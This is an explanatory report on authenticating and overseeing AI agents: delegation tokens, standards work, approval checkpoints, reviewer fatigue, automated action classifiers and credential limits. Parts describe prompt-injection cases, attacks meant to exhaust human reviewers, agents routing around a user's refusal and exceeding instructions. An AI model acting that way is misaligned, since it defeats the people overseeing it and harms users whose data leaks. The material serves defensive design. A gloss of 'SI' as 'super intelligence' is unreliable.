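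Purchases approved in advance depend on conditions that software can test. A program can compare $75 with $80, but it can't reliably decide whether the tickets are for "good seats". The report assistant could similarly use one signed instruction that fixes Alice as the recipient and a later approval for each additional contract.

### Problems that tokens don't yet solve

These designs are easiest to use when one person has one agent and every service belongs to the same organisation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* concludes that existing standards work well in that setting, as long as the agent finishes while its user is present. Longer jobs, shared agents and tasks that span several companies are much harder to support.

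A long chain of agents is difficult to verify. If the reviewing agent consults an outside research agent, which then requests one of the company's records, the records database should be able to trace the request back to the original user. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain do this, because no widely used token format includes a verifiable history of the delegation. Services also lack a common vocabulary for scopes. One company's "documents.read" may cover more than another's "files.view", so software can't always tell whether a step has narrowed the permission.

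South and colleagues suggest a partial solution to the vocabulary problem. The agent that receives a request would translate the request's limits into its own system's terms and send them back for approval. For example, an accounting agent might reply that it interprets the request as read-only access to the amounts and vendor names in one dataset. This makes misunderstandings visible, but it adds another approval whenever agents work together.

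Agents that serve several people raise a different difficulty. In a shared channel, an agent should disclose only what every member may see, which is the overlap of their permissions:

P(channel) = P(person 1) ∩ P(person 2) ∩ … ∩ P(person n)

Limiting the agent to the permissions that everyone in a channel shares would stop the finance chief's agent from revealing salaries, but *Identity Management for Agentic AI* notes that no popular protocol supports this. The shared permissions shrink as people join, so the agent might be able to answer very little in a large channel. A new member who can read earlier messages might also see information that was acceptable to disclose only before they joined.

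Frequent requests for approval cause consent fatigue. An agent that manages an advertising budget might make hundreds of changes in a few seconds, too many for anyone to review individually. The Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication standard lets the agent send a request to its user's phone and continue with other work while it waits. Otsuka and colleagues object that this can't keep up with how fast agents act. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* proposes setting limits beforehand, such as a maximum budget, and using the phone only for unusual requests.

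In its response to NIST, the digital identity company SpruceID criticised current OAuth delegation for requiring a person to approve each interaction. This is an exaggeration, because programs that use OAuth can renew their tokens without the user, but agents need new permissions more often than ordinary software does.

Finally, one organisation may have no reason to trust another's tokens. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* gives the example of a financial adviser's agent that collects data from a customer's bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single identity provider covers all three. SPIRE doesn't solve this, because it relies on control of the computers where the agent runs, and the credit agency can't inspect the adviser's computers. Draft standards would let one organisation exchange another's token for its own while preserving the original user's identity, but the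 organisations would still have to agree in advance to accept each other's tokens.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that agent identity needs to be designed from first principles, partly because agents are easy to copy and can behave differently given the same input. The OpenID Foundation, in its white paper, and NIST prefer to extend existing standards. The case for extending standards seems stronger for agents inside a company, where systems such as Block's already work. The case for a new design is more persuasive for long chains of delegation between strangers, where no existing standard covers the whole problem.

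### Where the standards stand

The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to reach their tools, began without authentication. Otsuka and colleagues report that by April 2026 its OAuth 2.1 rules for web connections required a safeguard against stolen authorisation codes and banned an older method in which a program collects the user's password.

These rules cover the connection between the agent's software and an MCP server, but not how the server then logs in to another service, such as Salesforce. In October 2025, developers often wrote their own solutions for that step. Otsuka and colleagues also list weaknesses in the protocol. Once an agent has authenticated to a server, it can use every tool there without a separate check. A tool call also has no verifiable link to the consent that justified it, so an investigator may not be able to connect an action with the user's original request.

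Identifying the agent's software has also been a problem. The protocol let any program register with a server and receive credentials, without linking the program to a known developer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* discusses a proposed alternative in which the developer publishes a description of the program at a web address, and the server checks it there.

NIST is working on broader guidance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from February, proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards apply to agents. It poses most of the difficult issues as questions for the public, including how to apply least privilege when an agent's actions are hard to predict and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. The project's first stage covers agents inside organisations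 and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it won't settle the question of trust between strangers.

The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Responding to a separate NIST request for information about securing AI agents, the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned that agents need detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the comments on the concept paper. According to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), the centre will now publish material and review feedback on a rolling basis.

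NIST's August post, which drew on the same comments, criticises five common practices: sharing credentials with agents, issuing credentials that last too long, granting broad access, running agents under users' own accounts, and relying too heavily on human approval. NIST argues that organisations can already fix much of this with short-lived tokens that work for only one service. It is less confident about consumers' agents, because a shop can't easily distinguish a customer from an agent that has her password. Credentials that would tie such an agent to its user are in early development.

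In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. It had announced in August that the next post in the series would cover principles for durable agent design, and the second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared on 27 October. The project eventually aims to produce a practice guide with example systems that organisations can copy, but in late 2026 it is still collecting comments.

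### Tracking, gatekeeping and who issues identities

Authentication also creates records of what people do. If an OpenID provider confirms every sign-in, it can see which services a person's agent visits. This matters little for the report assistant, because the employer already runs the systems the assistant uses. But a personal agent might contact a bank, a clinic and a dating site, and a provider such as Google could connect those visits to one person.

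South and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest giving the agent a different pseudonym at each service. Another option is a verifiable credential, a signed statement that the agent can present without contacting the issuer each time. The agent could then prove that it may book an appointment without revealing its user's name. These measures would reduce tracking but would also make investigations harder. If two clinics can't tell that the same agent has visited both, they can't easily discover that it has misused records at both. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes this tension as unresolved.

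Critics also worry that authentication could divide the web by admitting approved agents and restricting anonymous ones. A small developer might then need a large company's approval before its agent could visit ordinary websites. The web security company Cloudflare and others already support Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that lets an agent sign its web requests. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* acknowledges that a two-tier web would raise serious questions about openness.

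Supporters reply that many websites already block automated visitors, including useful ones. A website that can recognise responsible agents has less reason to block every agent. South and colleagues add that a social network could admit an agent acting for a verified person while excluding anonymous bots. This reply is convincing if websites accept credentials from many issuers, including people who run their own agents. If they accept credentials from only a few companies, those companies would decide which agents can use much of the web.

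It remains unclear who those issuers should be. Inside a company, the employer can register its own agents, as Singapore's framework recommends. For the public, South and colleagues suggest that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could act as identity providers or work with existing ones. Microsoft and Okta already sell identity systems for agents, but *Identity Management for Agentic AI* found that such systems have limited ability to work together. An agent's operator could also publish its own description of the agent, although Otsuka and colleagues point out that a malicious operator can write anything.

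Governments could provide a more independent source of identity. Otsuka and colleagues note that the cryptography in the European Union's digital identity wallet could be extended to authorise agents, though the EU designed the wallet for citizens. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an American intelligence official, wants agents to have digital IDs and said the US government did not yet have a unified system for establishing agents' identities across its agencies.

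## The case for human accountability, from company boards to end users

A signed token can prove that the report assistant's user approved sending the summary to Bob, but it can't show whether she read the summary first or whether her company should have let an agent send mail at all. Supporters of human accountability argue that better credentials will never settle these questions. Because technical limits can't cover every case, they say, named people must decide what an agent may do, supervise it and answer for the result.

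IMDA makes human accountability the second of its framework's four dimensions and gives several reasons why it is hard to achieve. Nobody has approved each of an agent's actions in advance, and several companies may have supplied parts of the agent. Automation bias, the tendency to over-trust automated systems, also makes supervisors likely to watch an agent less closely when it has been reliable.

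### Dividing the duties

IMDA suggests dividing responsibility among four groups inside an organisation. In one of its case studies, PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, divided responsibility in a similar way for a system that drafts research and analysis for internal reports. A user specifies the sections she needs, and three agents, working mostly in sequence, write a draft within seconds from PwC's templates and source material. The table matches each of IMDA's groups with its nearest counterpart at PwC.

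| Group | Main duties in IMDA's framework | Counterpart at PwC |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Set goals, permitted uses and limits on data access | The use case owner confirms that the system meets a legitimate need and stays accountable for its responsible use |
| Product teams | Design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it | The AI Factory builds the system, sets its guardrails and manages changes to the model |
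| Security teams | Set baseline safeguards and attack the system to find weaknesses | The Technology Risk Management Team assesses risks and advises on controls and access rights |
| Users | Follow policies, attend training and report faults | Specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it |

Several of these groups can contribute to one failure. If the report assistant sent Alice a confidential salary figure, leaders might have allowed it to read payroll records it didn't need, engineers might not have tested for leaks, and the user might have approved the summary without reading it. PwC's use case owner helps because one person stays accountable for the system's use and for making sure somebody oversees it, wherever the mistake began. PwC also has the AI Factory watch for changes to the model instead of leaving this to users, who probably wouldn't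 notice if a supplier replaced it.

PwC's system is a fairly easy case, though. It only writes drafts, and PwC tells staff to treat them as a starting point for their own judgement, so a specialist can correct a mistake before it does harm. An agent that sends mail or changes a database may act before anyone checks.

### Deciding what needs approval

IMDA considers it impractical to oversee every step of every agent's work, so it recommends requiring a person's approval at significant checkpoints. It suggests four kinds:

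- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions the user wants to check, such as purchases above an amount she has set

The report assistant could read the approved records without asking, but it would need approval to send the summary or open a database outside its normal work.

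Requests for approval should be short and clear, without long logs or raw data, but they should state the risk. IMDA also suggests matching the form of the answer to the decision. A reviewer can approve or reject access to a database, but editing an agent's plan may be better than rejecting it. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require the reviewer to write a justification first. Reviewers also need enough expertise to judge the request, which people who use an agent to write software may lack.

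A good request from the report assistant might include Alice's address, a list of the records behind the summary, a note that one of them is confidential, and a warning that the message can't be recalled. A request that read only "Send an email to Alice?" would leave out the confidential record, which the user most needs to know about.

### CodeBuddy's default approvals

Tencent's engineers use CodeBuddy, an agent that can plan, write, test and deploy code. IMDA presents CodeBuddy's default settings as a way to keep people in control without exhausting them.

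| Action | Default | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | No approval | Not applicable |
| Edit files | Approval | One session |
| Run shell commands | Approval | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Make network requests | Approval | Not specified |
| Use an external tool through MCP | Allow, ask or deny, according to rules | Depends on the rules; a new server needs an extra trust check |

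Users and organisations can adjust the settings for each project. They might let an agent make routine edits without asking in a prototype that has no access to live systems, but they should set stricter rules for a project that contains passwords or customer data.

Approvals for shell commands last longest, which seems odd because a shell command can do nearly anything the developer can. Tencent partly compensates by checking for suspicious commands, even ones the user has already allowed. For example, if a developer has approved a command that fetches documentation, CodeBuddy can require approval again when a similar command also writes an unexpected file.

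CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. Before backing up a database, it tells the user that it will save a compressed copy and leave the original unchanged. Even short commands can need explaining. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a command that runs a set-up script. The command looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. If the agent writes the explanations, a manipulated agent could describe a harmful command as harmless.

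### Detecting rubber-stamping

IMDA recommends auditing reviewers as well as agents. The override rate is the share of an agent's actions that reviewers reject or change, and a low rate may mean they approve everything. Very short response times can suggest fatigue or automation bias. An organisation can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

A low override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because it may mean that the agent makes few mistakes. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer would reject two out of 200, and a reviewer who never read them would reject none. A manager comparing rates of 1% and 0% could easily miss the difference.

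Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest testing reviewers more directly by planting known errors in an agent's work. A reviewer who misses several might need a break, different work for a while or more training. Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledge that this testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

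### What Claude Code's users approve

In 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. By August that year the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably for safe commands, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

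Many people stop reviewing individual actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved actions that users had set the agent to approve automatically.

Users are more likely to approve an agent's actions automatically as they gain experience. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used Claude Code for roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The study drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's public programming interface, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

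Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That may be a better use of their attention. But the figures don't show whether users intervene in time, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

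In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents and found that they rarely watched an agent while it worked. Some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. They put more effort into checking the finished code, but often assumed that the agent had followed its plan. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. The interviews took place in mid-2025, so practices may have changed since.

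### Three tests of human review

Usage figures can't show how many dangerous requests people miss, because nobody knows how many of the requests were dangerous. Three experiments from 2026 avoided this problem by deciding in advance which actions a reviewer should refuse. Anthropic hired paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to judge a mix of safe and unsafe requests.

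| Experiment | Reviewers | Actions they should have refused | Share they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | One dangerous command each | 86% |
| Yan | 34 people who approved every action separately | Seven actions each that went beyond the assigned task | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 people who saw an ordinary short request | Six unsafe requests each | 55% |

The rates aren't directly comparable, but in all three experiments people approved a large share of what they should have stopped. In Anthropic's experiment, testers also got worse over time, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

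Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing manual approval in its product. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, half the requests were unsafe, which probably made people more alert than they would be at work.

Not every extra action in Yan's experiment was unwelcome. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Another group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unassigned actions the agent asked about. People reported feeling in control under every arrangement Yan tested, so that feeling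 is poor evidence that a user has control. The simulated day involved no real money or data. Yan also compared whole arrangements rather than their individual parts, so the experiment can't show why the people who wrote rules approved more.

### Asking less often

One reply is that organisations ask for approval too often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. By the 300th routine request, the second system's reviewer may be approving everything, including a malicious action, even though that system appears safer. The paper's results come from modelling, not from tests on people, but arithmetic supports the point. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers took about 33 seconds per request with the most effective display, so 500 requests would take more than four and a half hours, compared with less than three minutes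 for five.

Attackers can exploit an overloaded reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind on possible attacks meant to cause approval fatigue or hide harm behind a benign summary. Among the alternatives to approving every action, it lists reviewing a plan before the agent starts and flagging irreversible steps. Plan review looks promising given the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code, but agents may not stick to their plans, as some developers assumed they would, so somebody still has to check what the agent did.

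Asking users for approval less often doesn't guarantee better answers. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model handled some actions automatically and sent the rest to the user. This cut the requests from 18 to ten. The model correctly sent the user all seven unassigned actions, but people still approved 46% of them. The day was too short to cause much fatigue, so fewer requests might help more in long sessions.

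### Asking better

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people decide better with more information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file. The report assistant could mislead its user in the same way by asking to send Alice a summary that contains confidential figures.

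Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions in total, with 20 people using each of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

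Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Arranging those facts better may have helped further, but the difference between the last two displays was small enough to be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

A clearer display of an agent's work can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which 12 people each checked the work of a web-browsing agent. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display. Some had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The studies were small, but they suggest that organisations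 should test a new approval screen with planted errors instead of asking users whether they like it.

### Sandboxes and automated checks

A sandbox can remove the need for many approval requests, which is why GovTech let its coding agents run some commands in one without asking. According to Anthropic, sandboxes are safe but need a lot of maintenance, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that approving everything inside a sandbox is safe only if someone has configured it correctly. A sandbox suits the report assistant's analysis of the records, but the summary must eventually leave the sandbox.

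Anthropic now relies more on automated checking. In August it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A classifier model checks potentially risky actions and blocks those it rates as dangerous or beyond what the user authorised. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions.

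In the tester experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for people. People caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. Adding a tired reviewer to a good automated check would therefore have made little difference for commands this obviously dangerous.

The classifier does less well when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic had earlier tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live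 systems themselves.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

Hossain and colleagues built an automated check that tracks where the contents of each file came from. With the check, one agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and completed only slightly fewer legitimate tasks. They tested it with two small, older models, and it needs a complete record of the agent's actions. They suggest that the software handle clear cases and send uncertain ones to a person, with an explanation of what is missing.

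Someone still has to decide what the classifier should block, examine its mistakes and answer for them. People would supervise the checks more and individual actions less, which seems a better use of limited attention, provided the organisation gives somebody time to do it.

### When nobody can approve

An agent working overnight may need approval when no reviewer is awake. IMDA recommends denying the action by default then, and also when an agent attempts something that no approval rule covers. In Claude Code's auto mode, which works similarly, Claude looks for a safer approach when a classifier blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask.

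Blocking uncertain actions prevents some legitimate work. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the record that their check relied on and set the check to block every uncertain action, agents completed only 77% of legitimate tasks. For the report assistant, a late summary is usually better than one sent to the wrong person. A hospital might decide differently about an agent that sends urgent alerts, so the organisation should decide for each task whether to block uncertain actions by default, and arrange for a second reviewer where delay is dangerous.

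An agent may also look for a way around a refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. If the user refuses to let the report assistant email Bob, the refusal should also cover sharing the file with him through a link.

### What end users need to know

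IMDA's fourth dimension concerns end users, whom it divides into two groups. One group only interacts with an agent, such as customers who contact a help desk. They should learn at the start of the conversation that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and decide, how it uses their data, and which person to contact if it malfunctions or they disagree with a decision.

Workday, which makes finance and personnel software, tells users what its recruitment agents can and can't do. For instance, an agent can compare candidates with a job's requirements but can't decide whom to hire. Each recommendation comes with the factors behind it and any uncertainties. A recommendation can still sway recruiters who see it before forming their own view, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their judgement first.

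Employees who use agents in their work need training as well as information. IMDA wants them to know which tasks suit an agent, how to instruct it and how it commonly fails, for example by getting stuck in a loop after an error. They should also have a way to report mistakes so engineers can correct them.

Ant International, a payments company, is trying out a way to give more control over AI agents to employees who understand the work but can't program. An employee describes a goal in plain language, and software drafts the steps an agent would follow. She can revise the steps before the software turns them into code, although she still has to notice if one is missing. The finished workflow checks its own results and stops after a set number of failures.

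### Why lost skills matter

IMDA also worries that employees will forget how to do the work themselves. Agents often take over the simple tasks that new staff used to learn from, so a company may eventually have nobody who can do a critical job when the agent breaks down. IMDA advises organisations to identify the core skills of each job and give people enough practice to keep them.

Oversight depends on the same skills. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over in an emergency. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to agents. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed spent a long time changing a font size because an agent had written the code. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI and rotating people between assisted and unassisted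 work. Their paper argues a position and reviews other research, some of it preliminary, so it doesn't establish how quickly skills decline or how much practice would prevent it.

### Who takes the blame

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described a danger in making people answerable for automated systems. The person nearest to a system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and its makers. Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

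An approval button could easily let a company shift blame to an employee. After an accident, the company can point to a log showing that she approved the action, even if it was her 300th request that day and the screen left out the relevant facts. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight already falls almost entirely to users, who rarely have the means to carry it out. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that another team had set up the agent and probably chosen its model, leaving the developer's own team to deal with the results.

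Under IMDA's framework, the deployer remains accountable. Its advice on clear requests, training and audits of human oversight leaves much of the work to the organisation, and a company that follows it would struggle to blame a user for missing something the company never showed her. But the framework is voluntary, so a company can ignore that advice.

Some of IMDA's advice also risks creating the problem Elish described. For example, it suggests that an organisation might ask users to double-check all the information an agent gives them. An employee can compare a draft with its sources, but a customer who asks an airline's agent about a refund may have nothing to check the answer against, in which case the warning would protect the airline more than the customer.

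It would be fairer to give people only the duties they have the information, time and authority to perform. The report assistant's user can reasonably answer for choosing Alice as the recipient. If the mail tool also sends the summary to Bob, the company should answer for that, even if the user clicked "approve".

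## Whether authentication can make up for fixed permissions

A company that is accountable for its report assistant would rather stop the message to Bob than explain it afterwards. Suppose authentication worked perfectly, so that nobody could forge or steal a credential and every service could identify which agent was making a request and for whom. The mail service would still deliver the message if the assistant's credential covered mail in general.

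Zhou and Zhang use cases like this to argue that a valid credential doesn't show that the user allowed an action. A restriction can disappear when software turns the user's approval into a credential. Later events, such as another agent's purchase, can also use up a permission while the credential stays valid. Defenders of authentication can accept both points and reply that every remedy depends on knowing who is asking.

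### The condition a credential has to meet

In Zhou and Zhang's example, the user approves sending one summary, S, to Alice, but the system issues a credential for sending mail in general. They express what has gone wrong as a condition that the system should have met:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

The symbols are easiest to read from the inside out.

- P is the policy the user approved, here "send S to Alice".
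- M(P) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that put the policy into practice, here a token for sending mail.
- E(M(P)) is every effect those controls allow, whether or not the agent ever causes it.
- α translates those effects into the policy's own terms. For example, it turns a technical request to a mail server into "send S to Bob".
- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits.
- ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right.

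In short, every effect the controls allow must be one the approved policy permits. The general mail token fails.

| What the token allows | In the policy's terms | Does the policy permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| A message to Alice's address containing the summary | Send S to Alice | Yes |
| The same message to Bob's address | Send S to Bob | No |
| A message to Alice containing the payroll file | Send payroll data to Alice | No |

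A single "no" breaks the condition, even if the assistant behaves perfectly in every test, because the condition concerns what the controls make possible.

The condition rules out tokens that allow more than P, but not tokens that allow less. A token that let the assistant write to Alice only during office hours would satisfy it, though it would prevent some useful work, and so would a token that allowed nothing. The condition also doesn't protect against a mistake in P itself. If the system had misread the user and recorded "send S to anyone at Alice's company", a token that matched this policy exactly would pass.

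To meet the condition, the system can put the recipient and content into the credential for the mail service to enforce, or check them before the request reaches the service. The detailed token described earlier already specifies Alice's address. It could also include a fingerprint of the approved summary, so that the mail service would reject any other file, but then correcting a spelling mistake would require a new token.

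Verifying a token's signature doesn't reveal that a restriction is missing, because the signature is just as valid on the general token as on the detailed one. Supporters of authentication could still fairly blame the careless translation for the omission, rather than the credential.

A correct translation can also become wrong later. Suppose a mail tool's developer changes it to send copies of messages to another company's archive. The tool's name and inputs stay the same and the old credential still works, but each message now discloses data to that company. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which describe the data a tool may read or send, who may receive it and what the tool may change. Software would compare the contract with the user's policy before each call. This check would miss the disclosure if the contract left out the archive, and would block legitimate work if the contract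 listed effects the tool cannot have. Where nobody can inspect a service's code, they suggest trial runs in a sandbox and monitoring of outgoing data.

### Two agents and one purchase

Even an exact credential usually describes what one agent may do, but the user's limit may apply to the whole task. Zhou and Zhang consider a user who lets an agent buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one. Both have valid credentials and stay within their own limits, but the user may receive two items.

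If a and b are the numbers of items the two agents buy, the credentials enforce

a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1

but the user wanted

a + b ≤ 1

Single-use tokens wouldn't help, because each agent would use its own token once. The agents need a shared count, and even that can fail if both read "one remaining" before either records a purchase. The system therefore has to check the count and reserve the item in one indivisible step:

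1. Agent A asks to buy the item. The system finds that one purchase remains and immediately reserves it for A, leaving none.
2. Agent B asks to buy the item. The system refuses because nothing remains.
3. If A's purchase succeeds, the system marks the reservation as used. If the shop confirms that the purchase failed, the system can release the reservation for B.

Distributed software has long used this technique. Agents complicate it when something goes wrong between the reservation and the shop's confirmation.

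### Retries after a timeout

Suppose A submits the order and gets no reply. The shop may have completed the purchase but its confirmation was lost. Ordinary software retries with the same identifier, so a shop that supports duplicate detection can recognise the repeated order and ignore it.

An agent may change its plan after the timeout. Zhou and Zhang point out that it might alter the order, split it or switch to a different tool, so the new attempt no longer carries the original identifier. For example, if A tries another shop, that shop has no record of the first order and cannot detect a duplicate.

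The shared reservation can still prevent a second purchase if the system treats the item as possibly bought until it learns what happened. Releasing the reservation too early risks buying twice, but holding it indefinitely could leave the user with nothing. The best way to find out is to ask the shop, but some services can't report the outcome of an order, and others can't cancel an order or recognise a duplicate. The recovery rules therefore have to differ between services, however well each authenticates the agent.

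### Withdrawing permission too late

Revocation has a similar problem, because what it can prevent depends on which stage of its task the agent has reached. The report assistant's stages are as follows.

| When the user withdraws permission | What this prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant reads a record | The assistant reading it | Nothing from that record |
| After the assistant reads it | Further reading | Any copy in the assistant's memory or draft |
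| After the assistant submits the message | Another attempt | The original message, unless the mail service can cancel it |
| After delivery | Further messages | The recipient's copy |

A refund can partly make up for an unwanted purchase, but nothing comparable exists for a confidential summary that Bob has read.

Agents also act quickly enough to do a lot before a withdrawal takes effect. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest planning for this with a simple estimate:

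actions after withdrawal = v × (TTL + δ)

Here v is the agent's rate of action, TTL ("time to live") is how long services may keep relying on the old authority, and δ is the delay before news of the withdrawal arrives. An agent that takes ten actions a second, with a TTL of 60 seconds and a delay of five seconds, could take 650 more actions after the withdrawal. Cutting the TTL to ten seconds would reduce this to 150. Short-lived tokens therefore help considerably, but the agent needs only one action to send the summary to Bob.

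### What authentication makes possible

These remedies work only if services can tell agents apart. A system can't reserve a purchase for agent A if agent B can pose as A. If both agents share one key, the user can't withdraw A's access without also withdrawing B's. Authentication lets an organisation enforce narrow, short-lived and revocable permissions against a particular agent, and trace an action to it afterwards.

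Authentication is also the most mature function, according to Otsuka and colleagues' review of standards. They find that authorisation and delegation work for simple cases but not for chains of several agents. A defender could conclude that engineers should keep existing credentials and improve the permissions attached to them.

That is a good reply, but it implies that authorisation is still missing. Otsuka and colleagues note that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do. The workload identities they consider most mature prove that a trusted program is running, but not what it will request next.

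*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that, for delegation to be traceable, the record must include what someone authorised, under what conditions, and how accountability carried through each step. A log showing only that the user delegated "send mail" to the assistant would identify both parties, but an investigator couldn't tell from it whether Bob was an approved recipient. The paper also argues that accountable people should decide in advance which actions need review and which nobody may delegate. The agent would then work within that policy but couldn't write it.

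Three designs from 2026 start with authenticated agents and add some of the information that ordinary tokens lack.

### Checking delegation at the time of each request

*Overlaying Governance*, from June 2026, moves the decision from the token to a live record of who has delegated what to whom. Tokens supply facts for this record, such as "this user has delegated to this agent", and the system consults the record whenever an agent makes a request. An agent may open a folder only if all of these hold at that moment:

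- some person has permission to open the folder
- an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent
- the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation the folder belongs to

In the paper's example, a developer delegates to a planning agent, which lets one agent read documents and another change code. A design document contains an instruction to publish the repository. The reading agent may treat the instruction as legitimate but can't carry it out, because nobody has delegated repository access to that agent. If the developer's delegation expires, every agent that depends on it loses access at the next check, even if the agent's token hasn't expired.

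*Overlaying Governance* proves that agents can't gain access unless the three conditions hold, and that adding them doesn't change what people themselves may open. But as stated, the proof requires only that someone with permission has delegated to the agent, not that the agent is working for that person now, which leaves a gap when people share an agent. If the finance chief and a junior employee both delegated to one agent, it could meet the conditions for a salary file through the finance chief's delegation while answering the junior employee. Running a separately identified copy of the agent for each user would avoid this, using authentication to establish which copy is asking and authorisation to limit what that copy can open.

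The extra checks were fast in the paper's tests, which used invented data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships. The median check took under 7 milliseconds, at most about a third longer than without the agent rules. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long, because a minority of checks in the largest models were much slower.

### Checking what the agent has already done

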